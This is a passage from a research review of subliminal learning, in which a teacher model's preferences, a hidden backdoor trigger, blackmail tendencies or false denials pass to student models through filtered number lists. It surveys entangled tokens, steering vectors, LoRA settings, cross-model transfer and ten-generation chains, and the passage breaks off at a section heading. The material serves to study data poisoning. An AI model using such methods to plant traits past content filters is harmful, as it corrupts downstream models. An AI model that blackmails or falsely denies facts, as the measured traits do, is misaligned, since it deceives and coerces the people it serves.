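To find entangled numbers, the team instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite, and looked for the most probable number among the unlikely answers. They then left out the animal and used the system prompt to tell the model that it loved the number. With the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. With 087, "owl" rose from 1% to become one of its five most likely answers. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, and the two methods succeeded and failed on several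 of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's number lists from those experiments than in other animals' lists.

The prompting results show only that the model associates the numbers with the animals. Reading the number 23 in instructions is different from being trained on data in which 23 is slightly too common. Zur and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the training data. Because the entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token to which it gave a probability below 5%. Its students' preference for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so nearly half of the effect remained.

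Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Simon Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens from the training data. Nief and colleagues varied the temperature at which the teacher sampled its numbers. The preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, which rules out any contribution from tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. Entanglement may therefore strengthen the transfer for some animals, but it can't be necessary in general.

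### Divergence tokens

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., ICLR 2026) instead traces the signal to *divergence tokens*, which occur where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Most tokens in a number list depend little on the teacher's preferences. After a three-digit number, for instance, the teacher has to write a comma whether it loves owls or cats. But after the comma, several digits may be almost equally likely, and the system prompt can tip the choice. A hypothetical owl-loving teacher might write 5 where a cat-loving teacher would write 8. Each divergence token is a small clue to the teacher's trait, and *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) explains how these clues add up over thousands of lists.

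This fits the first-order argument. The trait hardly changes the model's output at the comma, so $Jd$ is close to zero there and the student learns almost nothing about the trait. The same small change in the weights has a visible effect at a digit for which the model has several likely choices.

Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues tested the explanation by leaving divergence tokens out of the training loss, which eliminated the transfer. This removes the positions where one teacher's data would most obviously differ from another's, so the result isn't very surprising. It's still informative because the remaining tokens could also have carried a signal, since two teachers can agree on the most likely digit but give it different probabilities. Those differences apparently weren't enough on their own to produce the transfer.

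Schrodi and colleagues also traced the effect to the model's early layers. Nief and colleagues found the same in Qwen by switching on the LoRA addition in only some parts of the student. They recovered the preference by switching it on only in the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) in the first half of the layers, and only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

But a list of positions doesn't explain the outcome. A student could learn to write 5 instead of 8 after a particular run of digits without changing what it says about owls. Blank and colleagues raise this objection, and they focus their own explanation on what the student learns from those digit choices.

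### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a direction which, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour toward a trait. Blank and colleagues suggest that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector by itself. They measured the two vectors as average differences in activations $h$ over number prompts $x$:

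$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

The teacher's vector is the change the system prompt makes to the original model, and the student's vector is the change made by fine-tuning on the number lists. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's vector steadily came to point in the teacher's direction. For control students, trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine with the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1.

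Two directions can line up without either one causing the behaviour, so the team intervened on both vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while it writes the number lists, but keep its system prompt | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add the teacher's vector to a model with no trait prompt while it writes the lists | Students acquire the preference |
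| Reset the student's activations along its own vector to the original model's values | The student loses more than half of the preference |
| Add the student's vector to the original model, with no training | The original model shows the preference |

The first row is the most convincing, because the teacher's lists no longer pass on the preference even though it is still instructed to love cats. The third row suggests that something besides the vector may also carry the preference. With a teacher that was fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to love cats, resetting the vector removed over 80% of the student's preference, but adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced only 58% of it.

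The vector could explain how meaningless data can pass on a preference for cats. Adding the vector to the model's activations makes the model more likely to name cats. It also changes which digits the model picks, a side effect that depends on the particular model. A filter removes every mention of cats but keeps the digits. The student can reproduce the digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. To check the side effect, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to the original model and measured how well the model predicted the teacher's number lists. The loss fell from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about 32% of the improvement from the full system prompt.

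The first-order argument also suggests why training should move the student along this vector. If the teacher's activations are the student's plus $v$, the same calculation applies with activations in place of weights, so training pushes the student's activations in a direction whose inner product with $v$ is non-negative. In the real model, the team found that gradients from a cat-loving teacher's lists pointed slightly further along $v$ than gradients from neutral lists.

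### Can the vector predict which traits transfer?

Preferences for some animals pass easily from teacher to student, while others hardly pass at all. If the student is learning a vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this for 16 animals by adding each vector to the original model, which is called steering, and separately training a student on each teacher's lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.75. Steering couldn't bring out a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Steering did work for peacocks, and the student picked up that preference after ten passes over the data, though not after two. The steering results also predicted transfer in Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3.

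Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of small base models, but it disappeared when they controlled for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal. That preference is easier to measure than a steering vector, and it predicted transfer just as well. The correlation alone is therefore weak support for the vector explanation, though it doesn't refute it, because a longer vector could be what makes a teacher's preference stronger.

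The strength of the teacher's preference doesn't fully predict how much of it the students pick up, either. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned some of their teachers on synthetic documents to make them prefer bears. When the statements about bears came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but its students picked up much less of it. First-person statements produced a stronger preference in the teacher than third-person statements did, but a weaker one in its students.

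Students can learn a vector even if it has no meaning. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too, without acquiring any recognizable trait. Morgulis and Hewitt tried to recover a vector from the data. They first trained a steering vector to make a teacher produce a chosen phrase, such as the claim that AI is superior to humans, and had the steered teacher write number lists. They then froze a copy of the original model and trained a single new vector to make the copy reproduce the lists. The new vector closely resembled the teacher's. When they added it to the model's activations on neutral prompts, another language model could describe the hidden bias from the resulting answers.

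Morgulis and Hewitt also varied which layers of the teacher they steered. The student's activations shifted most at roughly the same layers, and subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations generally shifted the student the opposite way. These results are hard to explain if the student has only memorized which digits are common. They show that number lists can transmit a steering vector precisely. But because Morgulis and Hewitt built the vector into the teacher themselves, the results don't show how closely an ordinary trait resembles a steering vector.

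### Skills that a single vector doesn't reproduce

The skills that Dubiński and colleagues passed on through unrelated text are a harder case. They trained a steering vector directly on each task, applied it at one layer of the original model, and compared the result with the student that had learned the skill subliminally.

| Task | Steering vector | Subliminal student |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical function, inputs in the usual range ($R^2$) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
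| Arbitrary numerical function, inputs of an unfamiliar kind ($R^2$) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Letter counting, counts from 0 to 10 (accuracy) | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, counts outside that range (accuracy) | 0% | 11.1% |

The vector and the student perform similarly in the first row, but in the other rows the student's skill carries over better to new cases, even though the vector was trained on the task itself. These students must therefore have learned more than a fixed shift at one layer. Several vectors at different layers might still account for the difference, but the experiment doesn't test that.

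A steering vector can produce behavior that depends on a condition, even when the same vector is added for every prompt, because the network's later layers can respond to it differently depending on the rest of the prompt. In the version with 4.5 million number lists, the teacher's whole backdoor, which made it answer in French after a female name, came from a steering vector.

The digit classifier is a clearer exception. In a network of this kind, Blank and colleagues froze all the student's weights except the constants that each layer adds, so it could learn only fixed shifts in its activations. Its accuracy stayed close to 10%. Subliminal learning in that network therefore doesn't work by steering, although the first-order argument still applies to it. Steering vectors are probably the main way large language models pick up simple preferences, rather than the explanation for every kind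 of hidden transfer.

### How much do number frequencies carry?

If a preference shifts the teacher's numbers in much the same way in every context, the frequencies of the numbers might be enough to pass it on. Tang and colleagues tested this by taking the first number from each of a biased teacher's 10,000 lists and counting how often each number occurred. They then replaced every number in the untuned base model's lists with one drawn at random according to those counts. The new lists followed the biased teacher's number frequencies, but no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

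Across four preferences and three Pythia models with 160 million parameters, these lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists. Most of the signal in Pythia can therefore lie in frequencies alone, without any information from the order of the numbers. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, the lists produced only 5% to 36% as much transfer of a preference for elephants. In earlier studies of chat models, disrupting the order of the numbers in related ways removed most of the transfer.

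The tests differed in more than model size, so size may not be what matters. A larger model may also respond to its context in more detail. Its preference would then affect which digits follow which, and a single table of frequencies would average out much of that effect. The Pythia result isn't evidence for entangled tokens over steering vectors, since both would make some numbers more common.

With soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for animal words can carry the preference too. Tang and colleagues measured this effect in students trained on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. A teacher fine-tuned to love bears put bear-related words in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the base model did. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. A few related words could have stayed in, so the remaining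 transfer may not come entirely from a hidden signal.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Researchers also disagree about how the student has to be trained. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, in which the trained addition to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ is a product of two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its overall scale. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students at different ranks on 10,000 lists each and found that transfer first rose and then fell as the rank increased.

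| Share of answers naming the animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 2.1% |

Since training all the weights had produced no transfer, Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They argue that a student can fit the numbers either by memorizing their statistics or by learning the preference that produced them. A low-rank change has little room for memorizing, so it may favour learning the preference. In support of this, the single strongest direction in the LoRA matrices was enough to recover most of the effect at ranks below 64.

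But they used the same learning rate at every rank, and the best learning rate depends on the rank. Morgulis and Hewitt cite a later experiment, from July 2026, that found transfer at every rank once the learning rate and dataset size suited the rank. At low ranks, a higher learning rate was enough to produce transfer with 10,000 lists. High ranks needed more data, and full fine-tuning needed hundreds of thousands of lists. The lists also had to differ from one another. Forty passes over the same 10,000 lists helped the high ranks less than two passes over about 26,000 distinct ones.

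Divergence tokens could explain this. Any one choice of digit is compatible with many preferences, and repeating it adds no information, while each new list can rule out a few more preferences. This doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data. A low rank also isn't always an advantage. In the same experiment, transfer increased with rank when students trained on selected pairs of better and worse answers instead of number lists.

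### Optimizers and full fine-tuning

A similar disagreement concerns the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move.

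| Study | Teacher's trait comes from | Full fine-tuning | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Trained steering vector | Transfer | Transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Transfer | Transfer |

Blank and colleagues found that SGD failed to transfer the preference even when it reached the same training loss as Adam. They traced this to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients dominate each SGD step and overwhelm the weak signal along the teacher's vector. When they froze the 10% of weights that Adam slows down the most and gave the rest the same step size, the preference transferred without an adaptive optimizer. They couldn't reproduce Nief and colleagues' success with ordinary SGD.

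Morgulis and Hewitt had to search extensively for SGD settings that worked, and Tang and colleagues needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. Tang and colleagues also combined full fine-tuning with plain SGD in Pythia-160M, and the preference still transferred. That success is enough to show that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary. The failures show that a weak signal is easy to lose with unsuitable settings, but they can't establish that full fine-tuning on a teacher's data is safe, since the same team might have found transfer with more lists or another learning rate.

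### Why the system prompt matters

The effect may be most fragile when the context changes. A student's preference usually fades without its training prompt. To find out why, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens while the student was answering. Qwen's default system prompt begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. Keeping the addition on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the preference for cats and eagles, and switching it off only at that word removed almost all of it.

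The system prompt comes before every number list in training, so the student can attach what it learns to a word in that prompt. The test questions about animals share almost nothing with the training data except this prompt. When the team left the prompt empty, the effect became tied to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When they also left out the markers, the effect disappeared. The user name that switched on German in Clarke and colleagues' experiment seems to have worked the same way.

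The prompt can matter more than the rank. When both training and testing used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, students of the wolf-loving teacher named wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers, while students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in at most 1.3%. Changing the random seed used to generate the lists also affected the results much more than changing the training seed, so results from a single dataset can mislead about how easily a trait transfers.

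These conditions offer developers little protection. A company normally trains and deploys a chat model with the same turn markers, and often with a similar system prompt. Transfer also requires large amounts of varied data, but an SFT dataset like Olmo 3 Think's is already large enough.

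## Must teacher and student share an initialization?

Most students that picked up a trait from number lists started from the same base model as their teacher. But developers often train on outputs from another company's model, as the Olmo 3 team did with answers from QwQ-32B and R1. If hidden transfer needs a shared initialization, it can't occur in a student like Olmo 3 Think.

The claim that teacher and student must share an initialization has three versions. The strict version is that nothing hidden passes between models with different initializations, which a single clear counterexample would refute. A milder version is that sharing an initialization only strengthens the transfer. A narrower version is that sharing matters for data without meaning, such as number lists, but not for prose that any model can interpret.

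"Initialization" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the random weights before pretraining or the finished weights before fine-tuning. In the owl experiment, teacher and student shared both. But two models can start from the same random weights, train on the data in a different order, and become different base models. The first-order argument requires the same weights at the start of fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to such a pair.

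### Failed transfers between unrelated models

The original evidence for the strict claim comes from tests by Cloud and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues report that in these tests, the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from OLMo 3 7B and vice versa, then asked each model for its favourite animal 5,000 times.

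| Teacher's favourite | Qwen before training | Qwen after OLMo's lists | OLMo before training | OLMo after Qwen's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

They also trained students of different sizes from the same family on a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B's lists. The 7-billion-parameter student, which shared the teacher's weights, went from 2.0% to 67.7%. Students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. Being from the same family evidently doesn't help much if the developer pretrained each size separately.

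These failures rule out an effect nearly as large as the same-model one, but not a small effect. Qwen named tigers less often after training on number lists from a tiger-loving teacher, probably because training on any number lists lowers that rate. If neutral lists would have lowered it to 1%, then the tiger-loving teacher's lists left it 1.6 points higher than neutral lists would have. The table can't show whether this happened, because it compares each student with the original model rather than with a control student trained on neutral lists. The letter-counting experiment had a control student, and in that experiment the Qwen teacher's answers didn't help Nvidia's Nemotron.

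### What would two different models need in common?

The first-order argument shows that a shared initialization is enough for transfer, but not that it is necessary. Extending the calculation to two different models gives the condition they would have to meet for transfer to occur.

Let $d_T$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and $d_S$ the change that would give the student the same trait. On a given number prompt, $J_T$ and $J_S$ are the derivatives of the two base models' outputs with respect to their weights. The student takes one step toward the outputs of the trait teacher, and a control student takes one step toward those of the teacher's untuned base model. The effect of the different starting points is the same in both steps, so it cancels when we compare them:

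$$d_S \cdot (\Delta_{\text{student}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}) = \eta\,(J_S d_S)\cdot(J_T d_T).$$

$J_T d_T$ is the change that the trait makes to the teacher's number predictions, and $J_S d_S$ is the change it would make to the student's. If the two models are identical, the right-hand side is a squared length and can't be negative. If they differ, it is positive only when the trait changes both models' predictions in partly the same way, for example by making both write 87 more often. This overlap is possible but not guaranteed.

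Blank and colleagues tested something close to this condition. They extracted steering vectors for four animals and six emotions in Qwen and OLMo, then checked whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text the other model had written when given the same trait. Adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists. The team concludes that a trait's side effects on numbers are mostly specific to each model, which would explain the failed transfers.

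However, OLMo's vectors also failed to help it predict Qwen's unfiltered prose, where the trait can appear openly. That makes their failure on numbers weaker evidence that the numbers are model-specific. OLMo 3 Instruct and OLMo 3 Think share a base model, and each model's vectors did help it predict the other's text, though less so for numbers than for prose.

### Separating initialization from data

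Tang and colleagues ran separate tests of the things that two models can share. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They also used billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on three different text collections.

Three published Pythia variants were supposed to have their own starting weights and the original model's data order, but all three were trained from the original's starting weights. Their saved weights differed from the original's before training but matched them exactly after the first step, so something had reset them. The team confirmed this using the rows of the embedding matrix that belong to no real token. These rows only shrink during pretraining, so they keep the direction of their starting weights. The team therefore pretrained new models with different starting weights.

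The team also repeated the original Pythia's pretraining with the same starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Small numerical differences built up, so the copy ended with different weights. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on the data in different orders. The large advantage of using the same model therefore depends on having the same finished weights.

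In the hard-label experiments, the team fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. Each student trained on 10,000 number lists from a teacher, and its control trained on lists from the untuned base model. The score was the probability a student assigned to the animal as the next word, averaged over 50 new sentences.

For most pairs of models, the team combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 settings for training the student. Most of these combinations might produce no transfer, and an average could hide the few that did, so the team counted *exceedances*, students that score higher than every control student for that pair of models, whatever settings the control used. If a trait teacher's lists were no different from neutral ones, about 1 in 31 students would beat all 30 controls.

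In the Pythia pairs that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. When the team randomly reshuffled which runs counted as controls, 586 or fewer students beat every control in 95% of the reshuffles.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in points | Largest gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
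| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
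| **Between sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Here "initialization" means the random weights before pretraining. The number of exceedances was far above chance in every row, which refutes the strict claim for these models. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M can't share starting weights because they have different numbers of layers and internal dimensions, yet preferences passed between them in both directions. Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B also passed preferences to each other, even though their architectures differ, but the two models split text into tokens in much the same way.

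The median gains leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate what a typical student picks up. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, about four in five students failed to beat the controls. Half of the rest gained less than 0.8 percentage points. Nobody would notice a gain that small in ordinary use, but it is large compared with the probabilities of 0.11% to 1.24% that the small Pythia models gave the tested animals before training.

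The result also varies by animal. In those same pairs, the median gain among exceedances was 5.6 points for dogs but only 0.4 for pigs. In the pairs with different starting weights and the same data order, the result for lions was no longer statistically significant when tested separately.

### How much does a shared initialization add?

For the milder claim, it is more useful to compare averages over all students, including those that learned nothing. Tang and colleagues found that, averaged over four animals, same-model Pythia students gained 34 points more than students whose starting weights and data order both differed from the teacher's. Sharing only the starting weights added about 2 points on average, or 7 for dogs.

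In OLMo, same-model pairs again did best. But when teacher and student were trained on different corpora, sharing their starting weights gave no detectable advantage. The average was 0.3 points lower than with different starting weights, a difference well within chance. This may be because training on different corpora moves two models further apart than training on the same corpus in a different order, until little of their common start remains. But the OLMo models were also larger, and the team tested them with elephants, so these differences may explain the result instead.

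These averages depend on when training stops. Same-model transfer in Pythia peaked after 3 to 10 passes over the lists and then declined, while average transfer between different models was still rising after 20. Seventy-two comparisons in Pythia kept the teacher and its lists fixed and changed only the student. The same-model student stayed ahead throughout training in 70 of them, and a student from another model overtook it in the other two. In OLMo, the same-model student stayed ahead in all 15 comparisons.

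Many of the trait teachers wrote much shorter lists than the controls did, which complicates the results. Their students trained on shorter lists than the control students did, as well as on different numbers. The teachers had learned to name an animal and stop, and many also stopped early when listing numbers. The untuned Pythia-160M wrote 12.8 numbers per list on average, while the median dog-loving teacher wrote 1.9.

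Within a single model, list length can't be the whole explanation, because lists with the base model's lengths and the teacher's number frequencies still passed on much of the preference. Between different models, in two pairs with a teacher that preferred dogs, the probability of "dog" rose by 3 to 4 points, while no other animal measured rose by more than 0.1. This makes a general boost to animal words unlikely. But dogs were already among the two most likely animals in every Pythia model, so short lists may simply have strengthened an existing favourite. A control teacher that wrote equally short lists would be a better test of this.

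### Soft labels cross more easily

Tang and colleagues got quite different results when they used on-policy distillation. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and every student ended with a stronger preference for its teacher's animal than its control had. This happened regardless of what the teacher and student, both Pythia models, had in common, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

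The team then tried 30 pairings of different models, including larger Pythia models, an OLMo model from the chip company AMD, and small versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The preference for bears transferred in 26 of them. In 13, the student learned more from a teacher made from a different model than from one made from its own base. The more effective teacher had the weaker preference in 5 of those 13, so the size of a teacher's preference doesn't explain the result.

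Shared weights matter less here because the teacher's probabilities can directly favour the word "bear", and the student can learn to match them regardless of how either model represents bears internally. The two models only have to use the same token for "bear", and the team restricted the loss to tokens that were the same in both vocabularies.

With the animal names removed from the loss, Pythia-160M still passed some of the preference to a copy of itself, but almost none to Pythia-410M.

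This fits the narrower claim well. The open part of the signal passed between different models, while the rest seemed to pass only when teacher and student were the same model. But the evidence covers only one pair of models and one animal, and the rest of the signal may not have been entirely hidden. A preference that passes between companies' models through soft labels may therefore not be subliminal in any strong sense, even if the student's training text never mentions it.

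### Good teachers aren't always good students

Tang and colleagues found that transfer between two models often works better in one direction than the other, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on how similar the models are. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to itself, but it learned little from any of them. With number lists, OLMo models pretrained on the web-text collection C4 taught other OLMo models comparatively well, while those pretrained on the Dolma collection were better at learning. How well a model teaches or learns can also depend on the animal. In Pythia, the differences between directions were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

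The team studied the two abilities by saving a model at 13 points during pretraining and using every saved version both as a teacher and as a student. They described the transfer $M_{ts}$ from a teacher saved at step $t$ to a student saved at step $s$ by

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\,b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L},$$

where $a_t$ is the version's strength as a teacher, $b_s$ is its strength as a student, and the last term adds something when the two versions come from nearby points in pretraining. The formula accounted for 90% to 97% of the variation in Pythia pairings that the team had left out when fitting it. It did about equally well in three of four OLMo models and noticeably worse in the fourth, where it accounted for 70%.

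Suppose version A has a teaching strength of 0.9 and a learning strength of 0.2, while version B has 0.4 and 0.8. Ignoring the last term, the product is 0.72 for transfer from A to B, but only 0.08 from B to A. Transfer from A to a copy of itself is only 0.18, so a developer who tested A that way would badly underestimate how much A's data could affect B.

The abilities to teach and to learn a trait both develop during pretraining, but not necessarily at the same time. When students trained on number lists, transfer between copies of the same version stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, even though the early teachers already had a nearly perfect preference for their animal. In Pythia-160M, the version saved after 85,000 of 143,000 steps taught later versions better than it taught a copy of itself.

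The order was especially clear with soft labels. In all 33 sets of pairings, a teacher saved after 2,000 steps passed its preference to students from late in pretraining. Late teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to a student saved at 2,000 steps, evidently because a student that early could not yet learn it.

A failed transfer between two models may therefore come from a poor teacher or a poor student rather than from their different initializations. Qwen2.5-7B can clearly both teach and learn a preference for cats, since it passed one strongly to a copy of itself. But OLMo 3 and the other sizes of Qwen might be poor at learning from number lists.

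### Do the studies really disagree?

Blank and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning doesn't transfer between models, and Tang and colleagues conclude that it does. But some of the effects they describe may be about the same size. In Blank and colleagues' tests, OLMo named dogs 1.3 points more often after training on Qwen's lists, and the largest Qwen student named cats 0.7 points more often. Both increases are slightly larger than the uncertainty from sampling the answers. Among Pythia students that beat every control, the median gain was 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the data order differed.

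The comparison shows that Blank and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of the size Tang and colleagues usually found between different models. It doesn't show that transfer occurred in Blank and colleagues' failed experiments. Their uncertainty ranges don't cover differences between training runs, and without control students, a one-point change could have come from training on numbers of any kind. Most of their other rates fell or hardly moved.

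The studies also differed in how extensively they searched for transfer. Blank and colleagues report one rate for each pair of models and each animal, and their main experiments trained for two passes over the lists. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students and trained many of them for much longer. This makes their study better for testing whether transfer is possible, but less informative about a single ordinary training run. The strongest transfers between Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general ability to predict text. In OLMo-1B, training did little such damage, and some transfer still occurred.

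The other main difference is that Tang and colleagues worked mostly with small base models, while Blank and colleagues used chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Pythia, number frequencies alone can transmit much of a preference, and such a simple signal may be more similar across models than one that depends on digit order. Still, model size doesn't seem to strictly prevent transfer through number lists. According to Tang and colleagues, Simon Schrodi and colleagues had already found a few modest cases of such transfer between different models.

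The strict claim is therefore not true in general, but a developer who trains a large chat model on an unrelated model's number lists should expect much less transfer than in the owl experiment. That expectation doesn't apply to prose. Other researchers have reported that preferences and sentiment can pass between model families through ordinary text, and Conmy's student models picked up hereditary traits from other companies' models.

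It's still unclear whether the number lists that transferred a preference for dogs between Pythia and OLMo were meaningless. Some numbers have associations that any model could learn from the web, such as 101 with Dalmatians. Blank and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove lists with possible references to cats, including 9 for a cat's nine lives and 99, 97, 116, which spell "cat" in ASCII. Tang and colleagues filtered their number lists only by format. If a few numbers with such associations carried the preference for dogs, the transfer would support the narrower claim, because the data would have contained some meaning. Removing those numbers and repeating the experiment between different models would test this.

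## What happens to traits and variety over several generations?

One student's outputs can train a second student, whose outputs train a third. Along such a chain, a trait of the first model, the *founder*, may persist, fade or grow. The models' outputs may also become less varied, whether or not the trait persists. For example, later models could lose the founder's preference for owls but still write as wide a range of things, or they could keep that preference while the range shrinks.

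Most experiments stop after one student model. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still listed whether traits survive repeated distillation as a question worth investigating. One group had already run experiments with repeated distillation, and another published its results a month later.

### Projecting from a single step

The *retained share* is the part of the teacher's excess over an untrained baseline that the student keeps:

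$$r = \frac{s-b}{t-b},$$

where $s$, $t$ and $b$ are the rates of the trait in the student, the teacher and the untrained model. Two of the single steps between different companies' models give very different shares. If the share stayed constant, the excess after $k$ generations would be $r^k$ times the founder's.

| Trait | Untrained model | Founder | First student | Retained share | Founder's excess left after three generations |
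|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (Gemma to Nemotron) | 4.7% | about 100% | 26% | 22% | 1% |
| False denials about China (Qwen to Llama) | 1% | 44% | 35% | 79% | 49% |

On this projection, the third student would blackmail in about 6% of attempts, barely more than an untrained model, but would still deny about 22% of the facts. Small errors in the share grow quickly. Because of differences between the three Nemotron training runs alone, the excess left after three generations could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%.

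The constant share is an assumption that neither experiment tested. It would hold if every student started from the same model and mixed its teacher's behaviour with its own starting tendency in fixed proportions. A real student might respond differently to a teacher with a weak trait than to one with a strong trait.

### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran three chains of ten students each. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 answers that named the owl, then had each copy write 30,000 number lists. They filtered out every list that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the lists for the next student, and so on down the chain. They asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls.

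The founders mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The decline slowed over the generations. Each generation kept an average of 86% of the previous generation's rate between the first and fifth generations, and 93% between the fifth and tenth. If every generation had kept only 55.6%, the tenth would have mentioned owls in just 0.3% of answers.

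The first step differs from later ones because it goes from a founder trained on text about owls to a student trained on numbers. An invented example shows how this could produce the pattern. Suppose number lists pass on 90% of one half of the founder's preference at each step, but only 20% of the other half. The total falls from 100 to 55, then to 42.5 and 36.9. The share kept at each step rises from 55% to 77% and then 87%, because the half that is passed on poorly soon disappears. A projection from one step can therefore badly underestimate how long a trait lasts.

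The share also depends on what researchers measure. Vo and colleagues measured how far the models' activations had shifted from the original model's, along the direction in which the founders had moved. The first students kept 71% to 80% of the founders' shift, and the tenth generation still had 56% to 58%. The decline was slowing, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait vanishes or settles at some low level.

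A randomly chosen founder might pass on much less of the preference than the founders of these chains did, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three for having most of their number lists pass the filter. They had trained eight founders that differed only in their random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a further chain, whose founder wrote mostly text instead of numbers, the preference died out.

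A model can also keep a trait that no longer shows in its answers. When the team removed the system prompt used in training, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned an owl, but the models' activations were still shifted. When the team added those shifts to the original model's activations, again without the system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in up to 18.9% of its answers. Nobody has tested whether a student that shows no sign of the trait in any setting can still pass it on.

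### When a trait grows

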